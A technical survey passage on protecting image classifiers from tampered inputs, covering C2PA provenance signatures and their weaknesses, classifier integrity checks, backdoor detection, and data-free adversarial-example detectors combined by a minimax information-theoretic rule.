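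The main scheme for signing photographs from many different sources comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera that supports the scheme creates a manifest, which contains statements about the photograph, such as which camera took it, and hashes that tie these statements to the image data. The camera lists the statements in a "claim", signs the claim and embeds the manifest in the file. Software called a validator verifies the signature and the signer's certificate, then compares the hashes with the file.

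In February 2026, C2PA (2026) reported more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications. Version 2.4 of the specification came out that April. Signing is still voluntary, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip the manifest.

An attacker who can alter an image can also delete its manifest, which defeats the check if the defender accepts unsigned images. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), missing credentials leave the image's origin unresolved. They are evidence of tampering only if the defender knows that this source always signs its images and that nothing on the way removes manifests.

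An invisible watermark in the pixels can survive a screenshot and lead back to a copy of the manifest stored elsewhere. But a watermark that survives recompression may well survive an adversarial change too, so finding it doesn't show that the pixels are untouched.

Even when a manifest is present, the defender may not be able to trust it. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined the C2PA specifications, several validators and the programme that certifies products. They concluded that C2PA doesn't meet its own security goals. Version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but they say that version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns.

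For a defender with an image classifier, the most serious problem is revocation. If an attacker steals a signing key or tricks a camera into signing a false image, the manufacturer can revoke the certificate, but the specifications don't require validators to check for revocation. In one case, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, one certified validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

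Other flaws matter less here. The specifications let a signer exclude parts of a file from protection, and Golaszewski and colleagues used this to change the GPS position in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph without the validator detecting the change. An image classifier doesn't read the GPS position, but the defender should check that the excluded part contains no image data. In their full study, a formal analysis of the protocol showed that an attacker can also replace the trusted timestamp, which matters if the defender uses it to reject old images.

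Signatures can also cause false alarms. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file hadn't changed. Under the specification, a photograph's manifest should remain valid indefinitely.

The camera is another weak point. In current designs, the sensor sends its data along an internal wire to the main processor, which signs it. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) describes how an attacker could swap the data on that wire. It also describes a sensor, built by researchers at ETH Zurich, that signs its own data. Manufacturers would have to redesign their sensors to adopt this approach, and the camera would still sign a photograph of a printed adversarial image.

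*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, finds that high-confidence results aren't feasible when a conventional offline camera adds the provenance record, and calls for secure hardware inside the device. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) presents an AI-generated image that verifies as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app, which holds the highest security rating C2PA currently defines.

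C2PA signatures are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be if their security depended only on the mathematics. They still make casual tampering harder, since most interceptors won't have a compromised key or device. A defender who controls the cameras can avoid many of these problems by keeping a private list of trusted keys and rejecting any input not signed with one of them.

### Checking the classifier

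The threat model assumes that the attacker can't change the classifier. If the defender or the hosting company can read the parameter file, they can easily check this by comparing the file's hash with the hash of a trusted copy obtained by a separate route. A match proves that the file is the one its maker released, but not that the classifier is accurate. A file that was malicious from the start will also match.

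A customer who can only send in images and read the labels can't compute this hash. In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) propose test queries instead. Before releasing the classifier, its owner chooses a set of inputs and records the labels it gives them. Later, the owner sends the same inputs to the deployed copy. If the original always gives the same label to the same input, any different label shows that the classifier has changed.

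Suppose a modification changes the label of each query with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that s queries reveal it is:

1 − (1 − p)^s

Reaching 99% confidence takes 7 queries if p is one half and 459 if p is 1%. (The paper rounds these down to 6 and 458.) In one attack the paper discusses, inserting a hidden trigger into a face-recognition network lowered its accuracy on ordinary test images by only 2.35%. If that is also the share of labels that changed, the owner would need 194 such images for the same confidence.

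Le Merrer and Trédan therefore look for more sensitive queries. One of their methods makes small random changes to the network's parameters and keeps the inputs whose labels change most easily. Another uses adversarial examples close to the boundary between two classes. The owner has to keep the queries secret, or an attacker could make sure the modified classifier still answers them correctly.

Test queries need inputs with recorded answers, but the inputs don't have to be real photographs. One of the methods generates them at random. A defender without data lacks the original classifier's answers. Recording the classifier's answers now would reveal later changes, but not changes made before the recording.

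A defender who can send test queries from the source's end of the input path could use them to check the path as well. If the attacker alters one input in ten and every alteration changes the label, 44 queries would reveal the tampering with 99% probability. The defender wouldn't learn which real inputs the attacker had altered. The queries would also have to look like ordinary traffic, since otherwise the attacker could leave them alone.

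Hashes and test queries won't find a backdoor that was in the classifier from the start. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the classifier give a chosen label whenever a certain pattern appears in the image. An attacker plants it by adding mislabelled images containing the pattern to the training data. The classifier stays accurate on images without the pattern, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

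Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, search for such patterns after training. For each pair of classes, say cats and dogs, they look for the smallest single change that makes the classifier label most cat images as dogs. This change has to be fairly large in a normal classifier, but a very small one is enough if there is a backdoor from cats to dogs. A statistical test decides whether the change for any pair is unusually small. With ten classes there are 90 pairs to search, since cats to dogs and dogs to cats count separately.

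The search needs the trained network and a clean set of labelled images that covers every class. The set can be separate from the training data, and Xiang and colleagues consider it a modest requirement. They add that unlabelled images can work if the classifier is accurate enough to label them. A defender with no images can't run the search, but someone else could run it once for every user of the same classifier, and those users could compare hashes to confirm they have the same file.

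### Secrets that only the defender holds

Signatures require the source's cooperation. A defender can also use a secret that the source doesn't know to process inputs in a way that a white-box attacker can't fully predict.

In *Toward Universal Detection of Adversarial Examples via Pseudorandom Classifiers* (2023), Zhu, Dong and colleagues scramble each image with a secret key, in a way that loses no information and always gives the same result for the same image. They assign each category a random string of bits and train a classifier on the scrambled images to output that string instead of an ordinary label. A tampered image has features of both its original category and the attacker's target, so it should produce a string that belongs to neither. Using several classifiers with independent keys makes detection more likely. If each one independently missed half of all tampered images, all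 ten in a set of ten would miss the same image only once in 1,024 cases.

The price is that the defender has to train all these classifiers, which takes data.

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) combine a secret with an existing classifier. They represent pixel values as numbers from 0 to 1 and assign each position in the image a secret bit. They multiply each value by a power of ten, drop any fraction and move to a neighbouring prime number, down if the bit is 0 and up if it is 1. Then they divide by the same power of ten. For example, with a multiplier of 100, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 if the bit is 0 and 0.41 if it is 1.

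If the attacker raises the value to 0.385, it still becomes 38 and the result stays the same. Lowering it to 0.375 gives 37, which is already prime, so if the secret bit pointed up, the result drops from 0.41 to 0.37. This contradicts the paper's claim that the rounding would cancel any change of up to 0.01 here. An attacker who doesn't know the bit can't tell which of these small changes will affect the result.

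The detector compares the rounded image with the classifier's embedding of the original input, the list of numbers the network computes just before choosing a label. Embeddings of clean images cluster by class, and an attack pushes an image's embedding out of its cluster towards another. The rounded pixels should change much less. For each input, the detector finds the nearest reference images, once by rounded pixels and once by embedding, and measures how much the two neighbourhoods differ. It does the same with a few fixed reference points that summarise the clean training data. This gives six numbers, which a support vector machine, a simple trained classifier, uses to classify the input as clean or tampered.

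The secret doesn't replace data, because the detector needs clean reference images and the support vector machine has to learn from both clean and tampered inputs. A key that the source never used contains no information about what clean images look like, so the swapping argument still applies.

Kaul and colleagues tested the detector on four image datasets and two types of network. In the main test, on CIFAR10, it was over 95% accurate on 12 of 13 attacks and 85.7% accurate on the other, Gaussian blur. Blur distorts the pixels and the embedding in similar ways, so there is less mismatch to detect. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, accuracy on six attacks ranged from 95.6% to 97.8%. When the attacker knew the whole design except the secret bits and tried to fool the detector too, detection fell to between 84% and 90%.

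The "provable" in the title refers to a theorem that clean and tampered inputs differ by at least a certain margin. The margin depends on assumptions about the network and can be zero, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. It grows with the size of the change and the number of pixel values, so the guarantee is weakest for very small changes.

The secret also may not contribute much. With a multiplier of 10,000, neighbouring primes are so close together that the rounding moves a pixel value by less than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image. With a multiplier of 100 million, it moves the value by a few millionths at most. Yet mean accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7% for all multipliers from 1,000 to 100 million. If detection depended mainly on the secret rounding, accuracy should have fallen as the rounding became negligible. The detector probably succeeds mainly because it compares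 pixels with embeddings, and an attacker can imitate that comparison without knowing the secret.

### Which check to use

| What the defender has | Check to use | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Control of both the source and the receiving end | MAC with a counter or time | Tampering before tagging or after checking, stolen keys |
| A source that signs, and its public key | Digital signature, rejecting unsigned images | A dishonest source, tampering before signing, stolen keys |
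| Photographs from many sources, some with C2PA manifests | Validation with a revocation check, treating unsigned images as unverified | Stripped manifests, compromised cameras, photographs of altered objects |
| The classifier's file and a trusted hash | Hash comparison | Errors and backdoors in the original |
| Only the classifier's labels, plus recorded answers from the original | Secret test queries | Changes that affect none of the queries, changes made before recording |
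| The trained network and clean images of every class | Backdoor search | Ordinary adversarial examples, backdoors triggered by visible objects |
| The classifier's embeddings, clean reference images and tampered examples | Prime-quantization detector | Some blurred images, attackers who adapt to the detector |
| No cooperation from the source and no data | None of these checks on the input path | All tampering with inputs, unless someone else supplies a detector |

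## Finding detectors when there is no data to train one

A defender who can't authenticate inputs and has no data can still use a detector built from a third party's images, an unrelated public dataset or a large pre-trained model, or one that measures how the target classifier responds to small edits to the input. Developers describe several of these detectors as "zero-shot" or "data-free", but most of them use images at some point, often to choose the threshold or settings.

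### Detectors that third parties have trained

The simplest ready-made detector is a small network that takes the target classifier's logits as input. A third party trains it to distinguish clean images from attacked ones using the logits the classifier produces for each. Granese and colleagues combine four such networks, each with three layers of 256 nodes. CIFAR10 has ten classes, so each network receives only ten numbers per image. The CIFAR10 classifier is a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, and it labels 93.3% of the test images correctly.

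Granese and colleagues trained all four detectors on clean images and PGD attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.125. The detectors differ only in the objective used to generate those attacks, which was cross-entropy, Kullback-Leibler divergence, Fisher-Rao distance or Gini impurity. They were deliberately kept simple to show what combining them adds.

Networks trained this narrowly can miss some attacks. When PGD attacks used the Fisher-Rao objective and an L1 limit of 40, the network trained on Gini attacks detected none of the tampered images. Fisher-Rao attacks usually make the classifier confident in a wrong label, and this network had probably learned to treat uncertainty as the sign of tampering. The other three networks did poorly on FGSM attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.5, and the one trained on cross-entropy attacks did worst.

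Natural scene statistics (NSS) detectors examine the image instead of the logits. Photographs share certain statistical regularities whatever they show, and adversarial changes disturb them. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, reduce each image to 18 numbers:

1. For each pixel, they subtract the weighted average of the surrounding 7 by 7 pixels and divide by the local standard deviation, a measure of how much the pixels there vary.
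2. They fit a bell-shaped curve to the histogram of the results and record its variance and a number for its shape. In a clean photograph, the histogram is close to a Gaussian.
3. They multiply each result by its neighbour in four directions: across, down and along both diagonals. For each direction they fit a curve whose left and right sides can have different widths, which gives four numbers.
4. A support vector machine uses the 2 + 16 numbers to classify the image as clean or tampered.

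Dividing by the local standard deviation makes faint changes stand out in smooth areas. A change of 0.01 shifts the result by about 0.5 where the local standard deviation is 0.02, as it might be in a clear sky, but by only about 0.05 where it is 0.2, as in foliage.

For each dataset, Kherchouche and colleagues trained the support vector machine on 1,000 clean images and their PGD versions. NSS doesn't need the classifier at run time. In their system, flagged images go through a denoiser before they reach the classifier. With the detector and denoiser in place, a CIFAR10 classifier correctly labelled about 98% of PGD images made on a substitute network, almost the same share as for clean images. Accuracy was lower against a white-box attacker.

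More recent tests show that image statistics detect some attacks poorly. Granese and colleagues found that NSS does well on attacks that resemble its training attacks in norm and size, and less well on others. In 2026, Krakover and colleagues tested a wavelet noise estimator, a standard formula that measures fine-grained noise in an image and needs no training. For attacks on a Wide ResNet, its AUROC was 99.6% on FGSM and 97.4% on PGD, but only about 50% on CW and DeepFool. NSS uses richer statistics and may do better, but minimal-distortion attacks leave little for any such method to detect.

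### Comparing answers before and after a harmless change

An attacker tunes the tampering to exact pixel values, so a small edit may undo it while hardly affecting a clean image. The defender can therefore edit each incoming image and treat a large change in the classifier's answer as a sign of tampering.

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) run the classifier on the original image and again on a simplified copy. They simplify the image by using fewer colour levels, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, or averaging similar patches from nearby parts of the image. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 2. If the classifier gives the original 99% for "gibbon" and 1% for "panda", and gives the copy 10% and 90%, the score is 0.89 + 0.89 = 1.78. When the detector uses several kinds of simplification,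 it takes the highest score.

Computing the score requires no sample images, but choosing the threshold requires clean ones. Xu and colleagues set it so that at most 5% of clean images exceed it. This gave a threshold of 0.0029 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 1.14 for CIFAR10, a collection of colour photographs. A score of 0.1 would therefore raise an alarm for a digit but not for a photograph. A defender with a new kind of image and no clean examples cannot tell which threshold is closer to the right one.

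The edit also has to leave the classifier's predictions on clean images mostly unchanged. Reducing CIFAR10 images to one bit per colour channel changes those predictions so much that the threshold rises to 1.9997, and the detector then catches only 1.3% of attacks.

In these 2017 tests, the best combination of edits caught 98.2% of successful attacks on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues found these combinations by comparing detection rates, which requires attacked images. On CIFAR10, the detector caught at least 98% of every type of CW attack, but only 55% of BIM attacks and 20.8% of FGSM attacks. FGSM makes larger changes than CW, and these probably survive the simplification, so the classifier makes the same mistake on the original and simplified images. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a lower figure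 for CW on CIFAR10, 87.5%, but this is an accuracy and presumably includes errors on clean images.

Some consistency checks need more data than they seem to. Cennamo, Freeman and Kummert (*A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, 2019) make several distorted copies of the input and combine the classifier's answers into a signature. They interpret the signature using statistics from the classifier's training set, so the defender would need that set or a summary of it from someone who has it.

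The newest of these checks are for CLIP, which Krakover and colleagues' detector uses. CLIP learned from captioned pictures to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. It can classify an image by comparing the image's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a cat".

In *TTP*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) add a border around the image, a step they call test-time padding. They compute CLIP's embedding of the image with and without the border, then measure the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The detector flags the image if the similarity is 0.8 or less. They argue that tampering draws the model's attention to the wrong parts of the image and the border partly restores it, so the embedding of a tampered image moves much further than that of a clean one.

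With a black border, this detector was 98.5% accurate on average over eight datasets, and never below 95.7%. A white border gave 98.7% and a random one 95.8%. The attacker used 100 steps of PGD and changed no pixel value by more than 1.6% of the full range. Li and colleagues used the same threshold for every dataset and for three sizes of CLIP.

They also retested an earlier method, Test-Time Counterattack, which adds slight noise instead of a border. Unlike with padding, a tampered image is supposed to move less than a clean one, because the attack has made the wrong answer unusually stable. At the method's standard threshold, accuracy varied greatly between datasets and between versions of CLIP. Both methods also try to repair the images they flag. On the smallest CLIP model, the noise method led to the right label for 6.8% of attacked images, and padding for 39.7%.

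Of the methods here, padding comes closest to meeting the needs of a defender without data, because its threshold of 0.8 is published. Li and colleagues presumably used clean and attacked images to choose it, but the defender doesn't need any. The main restriction is that the target classifier must be CLIP, and the defender must be able to read its image embeddings. There is no reason to expect the same threshold to suit a ResNet. Li and colleagues also give detection figures only for PGD. For CW, DeepFool and FGSM, they report how often the repaired image gets the right label, but not how often the detector detects the attack.

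### Adapting a detector to the incoming inputs

Inputs keep arriving even if the defender starts with no data, and a detector can learn something from them without labels. Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022), in *DAD*, start with a detector for unrelated images and adapt it in four stages:

1. They train a classifier on any labelled public dataset. In the main tests this is TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs.
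2. They attack this classifier with PGD to get tampered images.
3. They train a small network to tell clean from tampered images by the classifier's logits.
4. They attach this network to the target classifier and adjust it on unlabelled inputs, some clean and some tampered.

A defender who can get a ready-made detector can skip the first three stages. During the fourth, the target classifier and the detector's last layer stay as they are, and the detector's other layers change so as to minimise

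L = L_ent − 0.8 × L_div + 0.3 × L_pseudo

L_ent is the average uncertainty of the individual verdicts, so reducing it makes the detector more decisive. Reducing L_ent alone could produce a detector that confidently calls every input clean. L_div prevents this. It is the uncertainty of the *average* verdict, which is highest when the verdicts split evenly between clean and tampered, and its minus sign means that minimizing the loss raises it.

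L_pseudo measures how much the detector's predictions differ from provisional labels. The method finds the centres of the "clean" and "tampered" groups, weighting each input by its current score, and labels each input by the nearer centre. It then updates the centres and labels, and trains the detector to match the updated labels.

Unlabelled inputs aren't enough to tell which group was tampered with, as the swapping argument proved. The procedure uses the original detector to identify that group, assuming that tampering affects logits in much the same way for unrelated images. It needs only logits from the target classifier, so it suits a defender who can't see the parameters.

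Nayak and colleagues report that, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10, their detector caught 91.42% of adversarial inputs made with AutoAttack, a standard suite of several attacks, and wrongly flagged 0.04% of clean images. AutoAttack could change each pixel value by at most 3.1% of the range. On the same classifier, the detector caught 92.6% of PGD attacks while flagging 4.6% of clean images, and 79.7% of BIM attacks while flagging 9.2%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, it caught between 73% and 82% of adversarial inputs.

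The test conditions were favourable to the detector. Half the inputs were tampered, and the detector adapted to the same images on which it was then tested. The set also contained both the clean and the tampered version of each image, whereas an interceptor delivers only one. A defender would also have to collect a batch of inputs before the detector could adapt, so the first users would have to wait or go unprotected.

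Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2023), in *DAD++*, keep this detector and change what happens after detection. The system now cleans every image, more strongly if the detector considers it likely to be tampered. They also vary the share of tampered inputs, both on CIFAR10 and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs:

| Dataset and attack | One third tampered: caught / clean flagged | Two thirds tampered: caught / clean flagged |
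|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, PGD | 93.3% / 7.9% | 86.9% / 0.3% |
| CIFAR10, AutoAttack | 91.9% / 6.7% | 90.4% / 1.0% |
| CUB, PGD | 84.4% / 3.0% | 86.2% / 7.3% |
| CUB, AutoAttack | 79.2% / 22.9% | 70.8% / 3.8% |

When tampered images were in the majority, the detector caught a smaller share of them in three of the four comparisons, but it usually raised fewer false alarms. These results don't clearly support Nayak and colleagues' conclusion that the detector does better when most images are tampered.

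On CIFAR10, the detector's bias toward an even split is mild. It flagged 36% of all inputs when a third of the images had been altered by PGD attacks, and 58% when two thirds had been. Both figures are closer to one half than the true shares are.

The attacker controls the share of inputs that are tampered, and detection could be much worse with more extreme mixtures. A detector that split the inputs evenly would flag about half of the clean ones if the attacker altered one input in a hundred, and would let half of the tampered ones through if the attacker altered every input. The actual detector would probably do better than that, but Nayak and colleagues tested no mixture more uneven than two to one. In a stream that is almost entirely tampered, the two groups may also be two kinds of attack, with one of them labelled clean.

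The choice of unrelated data matters too. On CUB with PGD attacks, a detector that started from Fashion-MNIST flagged 24.1% of clean images, while one that started from photographs of house numbers and used a different network flagged 1.0%. Nayak and colleagues sensibly recommend colour images over greyscale ones, but a defender without labelled images couldn't tell whether a dataset was a good choice.

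### Using large pre-trained models

CLIP can also be used to check the inputs to a different classifier. The detector of Krakover and colleagues measures how similar each image's CLIP embedding is to those of ten captions, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with pixel-level manipulation". To combine the ten similarities into one score, the detector first computes them for 200 clean images from the target dataset and rescales each similarity to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then finds the direction in which the clean images vary most, known as the first principal component. The score of a new image is its position along that direction.

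Krakover and colleagues call the method zero-shot because nobody trains a network on attacks, but the 200 clean images have to resemble the inputs that will arrive. The researchers also used attacked images to design the method. They chose the captions by hand, based on how well they worked on a validation set. Similar captions could perform very differently. "An image with noise" separated clean from tampered images well, while "A noisy image" was useless for every attack. They also compared ways of merging the ten similarities on clean and attacked images, but the merging rule mattered less than the captions. Using the principal component gave an average AUROC of 92.5%, and taking the highest value gave 91.5%. A defender can reuse the captions and the merging rule but still has to find the clean images.

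The tests used seven attacks on four classifiers for Tiny-ImageNet. The average AUROC was between 92% and 94% for three classifiers and 85% for the fourth, ConvNeXt-Tiny. For PGD, the AUROC was at least 95% on every classifier. CW and DeepFool were much harder to detect, with AUROCs of 63% to 86%. Krakover and colleagues found that the changes these two attacks make tend to follow the edges in the image, while those made by the other attacks look more like random noise, to which CLIP is sensitive. They scored each attack separately, which is an easier test than the strict rule for multi-armed attacks. They report no threshold, and setting one would take more clean images.

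Vision-language models that answer questions can also judge an image directly. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find adversarial patches, which are visible, printable patterns that make a classifier or object detector fail. This detector covers a different threat from most of the attacks described so far, because a patch isn't a small change.

Kazoom and colleagues detect patches by retrieving similar examples. They first paste known patches onto ordinary photographs at random positions, cut the photographs into a grid, and store the embeddings of the squares that contain part of a patch. They then compare each square of a new image with this collection, put the closest patches and some attacked images into a prompt, and ask the model whether the new image contains a patch.

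Four models were tested on APRICOT, a set of 873 photographs of scenes with printed patches. Without worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 45% to 63%, depending on the model and the size of the patch. With four examples, it was 88% to 98%. Smoothing the image, one of the edits in feature squeezing, scored 34% to 42% in the same comparison. Every APRICOT photograph contains a patch, so these results give little information about false alarms. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need fewer examples.

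This detector requires no training, but it needs a stored collection of attacks, which Kazoom and colleagues acknowledge has to be representative. They also used labelled images to set the similarity threshold of 0.77. An interceptor is likely to make small changes, which may leave nothing visible to look up. Such changes can also fool vision-language models, as the attacks on Qwen3-VL showed.

### What data each detector uses

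The samples in this table may come from the developer or the defender. The tests differ in attacks, datasets and measures, so the last column isn't a ranking.

| Detector | Access to the target classifier | Clean samples | Attack samples | Data for the threshold | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit networks, Granese and colleagues | Logits | A third party's training images | PGD images, one objective per network | No fixed threshold, labelled images in tests | Gini network caught 0% of Fisher-Rao PGD attacks (CIFAR10, L1 limit 40) |
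| NSS, Kherchouche and colleagues | None when running | 1,000 per dataset | 1,000 PGD images per dataset | The same 2,000 images | About 98% of PGD images labelled correctly after denoising (CIFAR10, attacks made on a substitute network) |
| Feature squeezing, Xu and colleagues | Class probabilities, several runs per image | None for the score | Used to choose the edits | About 550 clean images for CIFAR10 | 84.5% of successful attacks caught, about 5% of clean images flagged (CIFAR10, 11 attacks) |
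| Test-time padding, Li and colleagues | CLIP image embeddings, two runs per image | None from the defender | None from the defender | None, fixed at 0.8 | 98.5% accuracy (PGD, eight datasets) |
| DAD, Nayak and colleagues | Logits | A public dataset, plus unlabelled inputs | PGD images from the public dataset, plus unlabelled inputs | None, picks the likelier verdict | 91.42% caught, 0.04% of clean images flagged (AutoAttack, CIFAR10, ResNet-18, half tampered) |
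| DAD++, Nayak and colleagues | Logits | As for DAD | As for DAD | None, uses the score directly | 91.9% caught, 6.7% of clean images flagged (AutoAttack, CIFAR10, one third tampered) |
| CLIP captions, Krakover and colleagues | None | 200 from the target dataset | Used to choose the captions and merging rule | No threshold given | Average AUROC 85% to 93% (seven attacks, Tiny-ImageNet) |
| Retrieval, Kazoom and colleagues | None | Ordinary photographs to paste patches onto | A stored collection of patches | Labelled clean and attacked images | 88% to 98% accuracy with four examples (printed patches, APRICOT) |

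A defender with no data at all could run the logit networks or NSS if a third party had already trained them for the right images and classifier. The defender could use padding if the classifier is CLIP, and DAD if they can wait for a batch of inputs and have reason to think that neither clean nor tampered inputs are rare. For feature squeezing and the CLIP captions, someone else would have to supply clean images or the numbers derived from them.

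### Choosing a pool

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect will usually want several detectors, and they should rely on different evidence. The four logit networks of Granese and colleagues all take the same ten logits as input. If a tampered image produces ordinary-looking logits, all four will probably miss it, however the defender combines them. Adding NSS would help more than adding a fifth logit network, because NSS uses the pixels.

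The published results suggest that feature squeezing would also pair well with either the wavelet estimator or the CLIP captions. Those two detect FGSM attacks well and CW attacks much less well, while feature squeezing caught nearly all CW attacks on CIFAR10 but only a fifth of FGSM attacks. These figures come from different datasets and tests nine years apart, so the weaknesses may not cancel out exactly. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that CW makes small changes, which leave little noise to measure but are easy to undo, while FGSM makes larger ones, which leave more noise but are harder to undo.

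The detectors should also be trained on different attacks. Granese and colleagues' theory assumes that the pool contains at least one effective detector for every method the attacker may use. Their four detectors cover four attack objectives, but all were trained on PGD attacks with the same norm and limit. A better pool would include detectors trained on small and large changes, several norms and minimal-distortion attacks. A defender without data can't test whether a pool has this coverage, and has to ask each supplier which attacks, limits and classifier they used.

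Krakover and colleagues' retest of an older method, the Mahalanobis detector, shows what can happen when this information is missing. The detector measures how far the classifier's internal values lie from those of clean images. When the researchers tuned it separately for each attack on a ResNet34, its average AUROC was 79%. Without information about the attack, the average fell to 39%, and the figure for PGD fell to 13%. An AUROC of 13% means the detector usually rates clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones, so reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 87%. A defender without labelled images would not notice the error and would trust the detector as it is.

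Finally, the scores have to be comparable. Granese and colleagues accept any detector into the pool if it outputs a confidence that an input is tampered, but several methods described here output something else. Feature squeezing gives a number from 0 to 2, the CLIP captions give a score with no fixed minimum or maximum, and padding gives a similarity that is lower for tampered images. Dividing a feature-squeezing score by 2 puts it between 0 and 1 but doesn't make it a probability, because the alarm threshold would then be 0.0015 on MNIST and 0.57 on CIFAR10.

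Two detectors that both output probabilities can still give different scores for the same evidence. Suppose one supplier trained on equal numbers of clean and tampered images, and another on nine clean images for every tampered one. Evidence that scores 0.9 on the first detector should score 0.5 on the second. The defender can correct for this if both suppliers disclose their ratio of clean to tampered images. Converting a raw score into a probability takes labelled images, which the defender lacks, so the supplier should do it before handing over the detector.

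## Combining detectors by the minimax rule

Suppose four detectors that output comparable probabilities score one image 0.95, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The defender can't tell which detector to believe. Granese and colleagues choose the combined score that keeps the worst case as mild as possible, whichever detector is right. The defender calculates a new combined score for each image, using only the detectors' scores.

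### Entropy, cross-entropy and divergence

A score s gives the image a probability s of being tampered and 1 − s of being clean. The entropy of the score measures how uncertain it leaves the matter:

H(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)

ln is the natural logarithm, so entropy is measured in nats, and 0 × ln 0 counts as 0. Entropy is 0 when the score is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.693) when the score is 0.5. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 both have an entropy of 0.199.

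Now suppose the defender reports a combined score q. The usual penalty, called log loss, is −ln q if the image turns out to be tampered and −ln(1 − q) if it turns out to be clean. It punishes confident mistakes heavily. Reporting 0.6 for a clean image costs 0.92, while reporting 0.99 costs 4.6. If the true probability of tampering is s, the average penalty is the cross-entropy:

C(s, q) = −s ln q − (1 − s) ln(1 − q)

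The best report is q = s, and even that costs H(s) on average. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the extra cost of reporting q instead:

D(s‖q) = C(s, q) − H(s) = s ln(s/q) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − q))

Barni and Tondi's defender compares this quantity with a threshold, although they use base-2 logarithms. It is zero only when q equals s. If s is 0.9, reporting 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.37, and reporting 0.1 gives 1.76.

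### From the worst case to a weighted mixture

Call the detectors' scores s₁ to s_K. Granese and colleagues start from this objective:

minimise over q the largest of C(s₁, q), …, C(s_K, q)

The combined score q can be any number from 0 to 1 and doesn't have to match any detector's score. The defender picks q, and an imaginary opponent then chooses which detector's score is the true probability. The opponent's choice represents the attacker's choice of method, since the theory pairs each method with a detector trained to catch it.

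Granese and colleagues describe this objective as computationally intractable and replace it with an upper bound. Each cross-entropy is an entropy plus a divergence, and the largest sum can't exceed the largest entropy plus the largest divergence:

max C(s_k, q) ≤ max H(s_k) + max D(s_k‖q)

The entropy term doesn't depend on q, so minimising the bound means minimising the largest divergence. The bound can be loose. For the four scores above, its minimum is 1.106, while the smallest worst-case cross-entropy is 0.693. A score that minimises the bound therefore need not minimise the original objective.

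The rest of the derivation turns the smallest worst-case divergence into a set of weights:

1. Let the opponent choose detectors at random, with weights w₁ to w_K that add up to 1. This changes nothing, because an average can't exceed its largest term and the opponent can still put all the weight on the worst detector. The problem is now to minimise over q the largest possible value of Σ w_k D(s_k‖q), where the opponent chooses the weights.
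2. Swap the order, so that the opponent chooses the weights before the defender chooses q. In most games, moving second is an advantage. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that here it isn't, because the payoff is linear in the weights and convex in q, meaning that its graph against q never bends downwards.
3. Find the best q for given weights. Let m = Σ w_k s_k be the weighted average of the scores. Expanding the logarithms gives

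   Σ w_k D(s_k‖q) = Σ w_k D(s_k‖m) + D(m‖q)

   Only the last term depends on q, and it falls to zero when q = m.
4. Find the weights that maximise what is left, which equals

   I(w) = H(m) − Σ w_k H(s_k)

The quantity I is the mutual information between the detector index and the verdict when a detector is drawn at random according to the weights and its verdict is "tampered" with probability equal to its score. It measures how much someone who sees only the verdict learns about which detector produced it. If all the detectors give the same score, the verdict gives no information about which detector produced it, so I is zero.

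The combined score is therefore q* = Σ w*_k s_k, where w* are the weights that maximise I. These weights favour detectors that disagree and do not depend on how accurate each detector is.

Information theorists call the maximum of I the capacity of a channel, in this case an imaginary one whose input is the detector index and whose output is the verdict. The theorem behind the derivation comes from data compression. Redundancy is the extra length a compressed message has because the designer of the code doesn't know which of several sources will produce the data. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) credits Gallager with showing that the smallest worst-case redundancy equals the capacity. Merhav and Feder later proved that the code that achieves this minimum is also close to the best possible for most sources besides the worst ones. In Granese and colleagues'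 rule, the detectors take the place of the sources.

### Computing the weights

Granese and colleagues find the weights with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for computing capacity:

1. Give every detector the weight 1/K.
2. Compute the weighted average m = Σ w_k s_k.
3. Compute each detector's divergence from it, D_k = D(s_k‖m).
4. Multiply each weight by e^(D_k), then divide all the weights by their sum.
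5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing. The combined score is the final m.

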